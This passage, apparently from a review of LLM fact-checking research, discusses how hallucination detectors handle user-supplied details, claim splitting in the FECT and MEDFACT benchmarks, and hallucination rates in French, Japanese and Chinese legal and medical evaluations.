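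Checkers can easily miss what the user has said. In one of the consumer-law chats, the chatbot drafted a formal notice with an email address the user had supplied, and Anaokar and colleagues' detector flagged the address because it wasn't in the legal documents. Acting on that flag would have removed a correct detail from the notice. The same detector accepted a plausible but false street address for an airline's office, even though the address appeared nowhere in the documents.

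Statements about feelings can also be checked when the conversation is the source. *FECT* (2025), which covers summaries of calls to service centres, splits "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the reason. The last claim matters because a customer might mention a late parcel but be annoyed about the price.

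### Languages other than English

Moving to another language can affect the source as well as the models, because a Wikipedia edition with fewer articles leaves more statements unverifiable.

The legal studies offer some indirect evidence. Das and colleagues found that a system using Llama-3.1-8B and keyword search had a hallucination rate of 4.6% for the GDPR in English and 17.9% for the civil code in French. With GPT-5, the rates were 1.5% and 1.2%. This suggests that moving from the GDPR set to the civil code set was harder for the small model, but language may not be the cause because the sets also differed in their laws and questions.

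*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that models hallucinated 66.9% of their mentions of earlier court decisions, compared with 14.8% of their mentions of laws. Putting the relevant laws in the prompt lowered the overall hallucination rate for every model.

The most detailed test of checkers is in Chinese. For *MEDFACT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer 1,321 medical questions and split the answers into 7,409 claims. Another model proposed verdicts based on web pages, and annotators with medical backgrounds corrected them. Each claim received one of five labels, which included "partially supported".

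The best model without special training, GLM-4-32B, had an average F1 score of 46.8 across the labels, compared with 77.0 for people on a sample of claims. Its accuracy was 70.0% and GPT-4o's was 67.5%, while answering "supported" every time would have scored 64.0%. Only about 15 of the 1,159 test claims were refuted, so the results provide little evidence of how well the models catch false statements.

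One error involved a claim that had not been fully split: that meditation, yoga and breathing exercises can all relieve stress. The evidence covered only meditation, but the model labelled the claim "supported", while the annotators had chosen "partially supported". Splitting it into three claims would have shown that yoga and breathing exercises still needed evidence. Mistakes like this can happen in any language, and without a matching English test, nobody can tell how much of the gap between models and people is due to the test being in Chinese.
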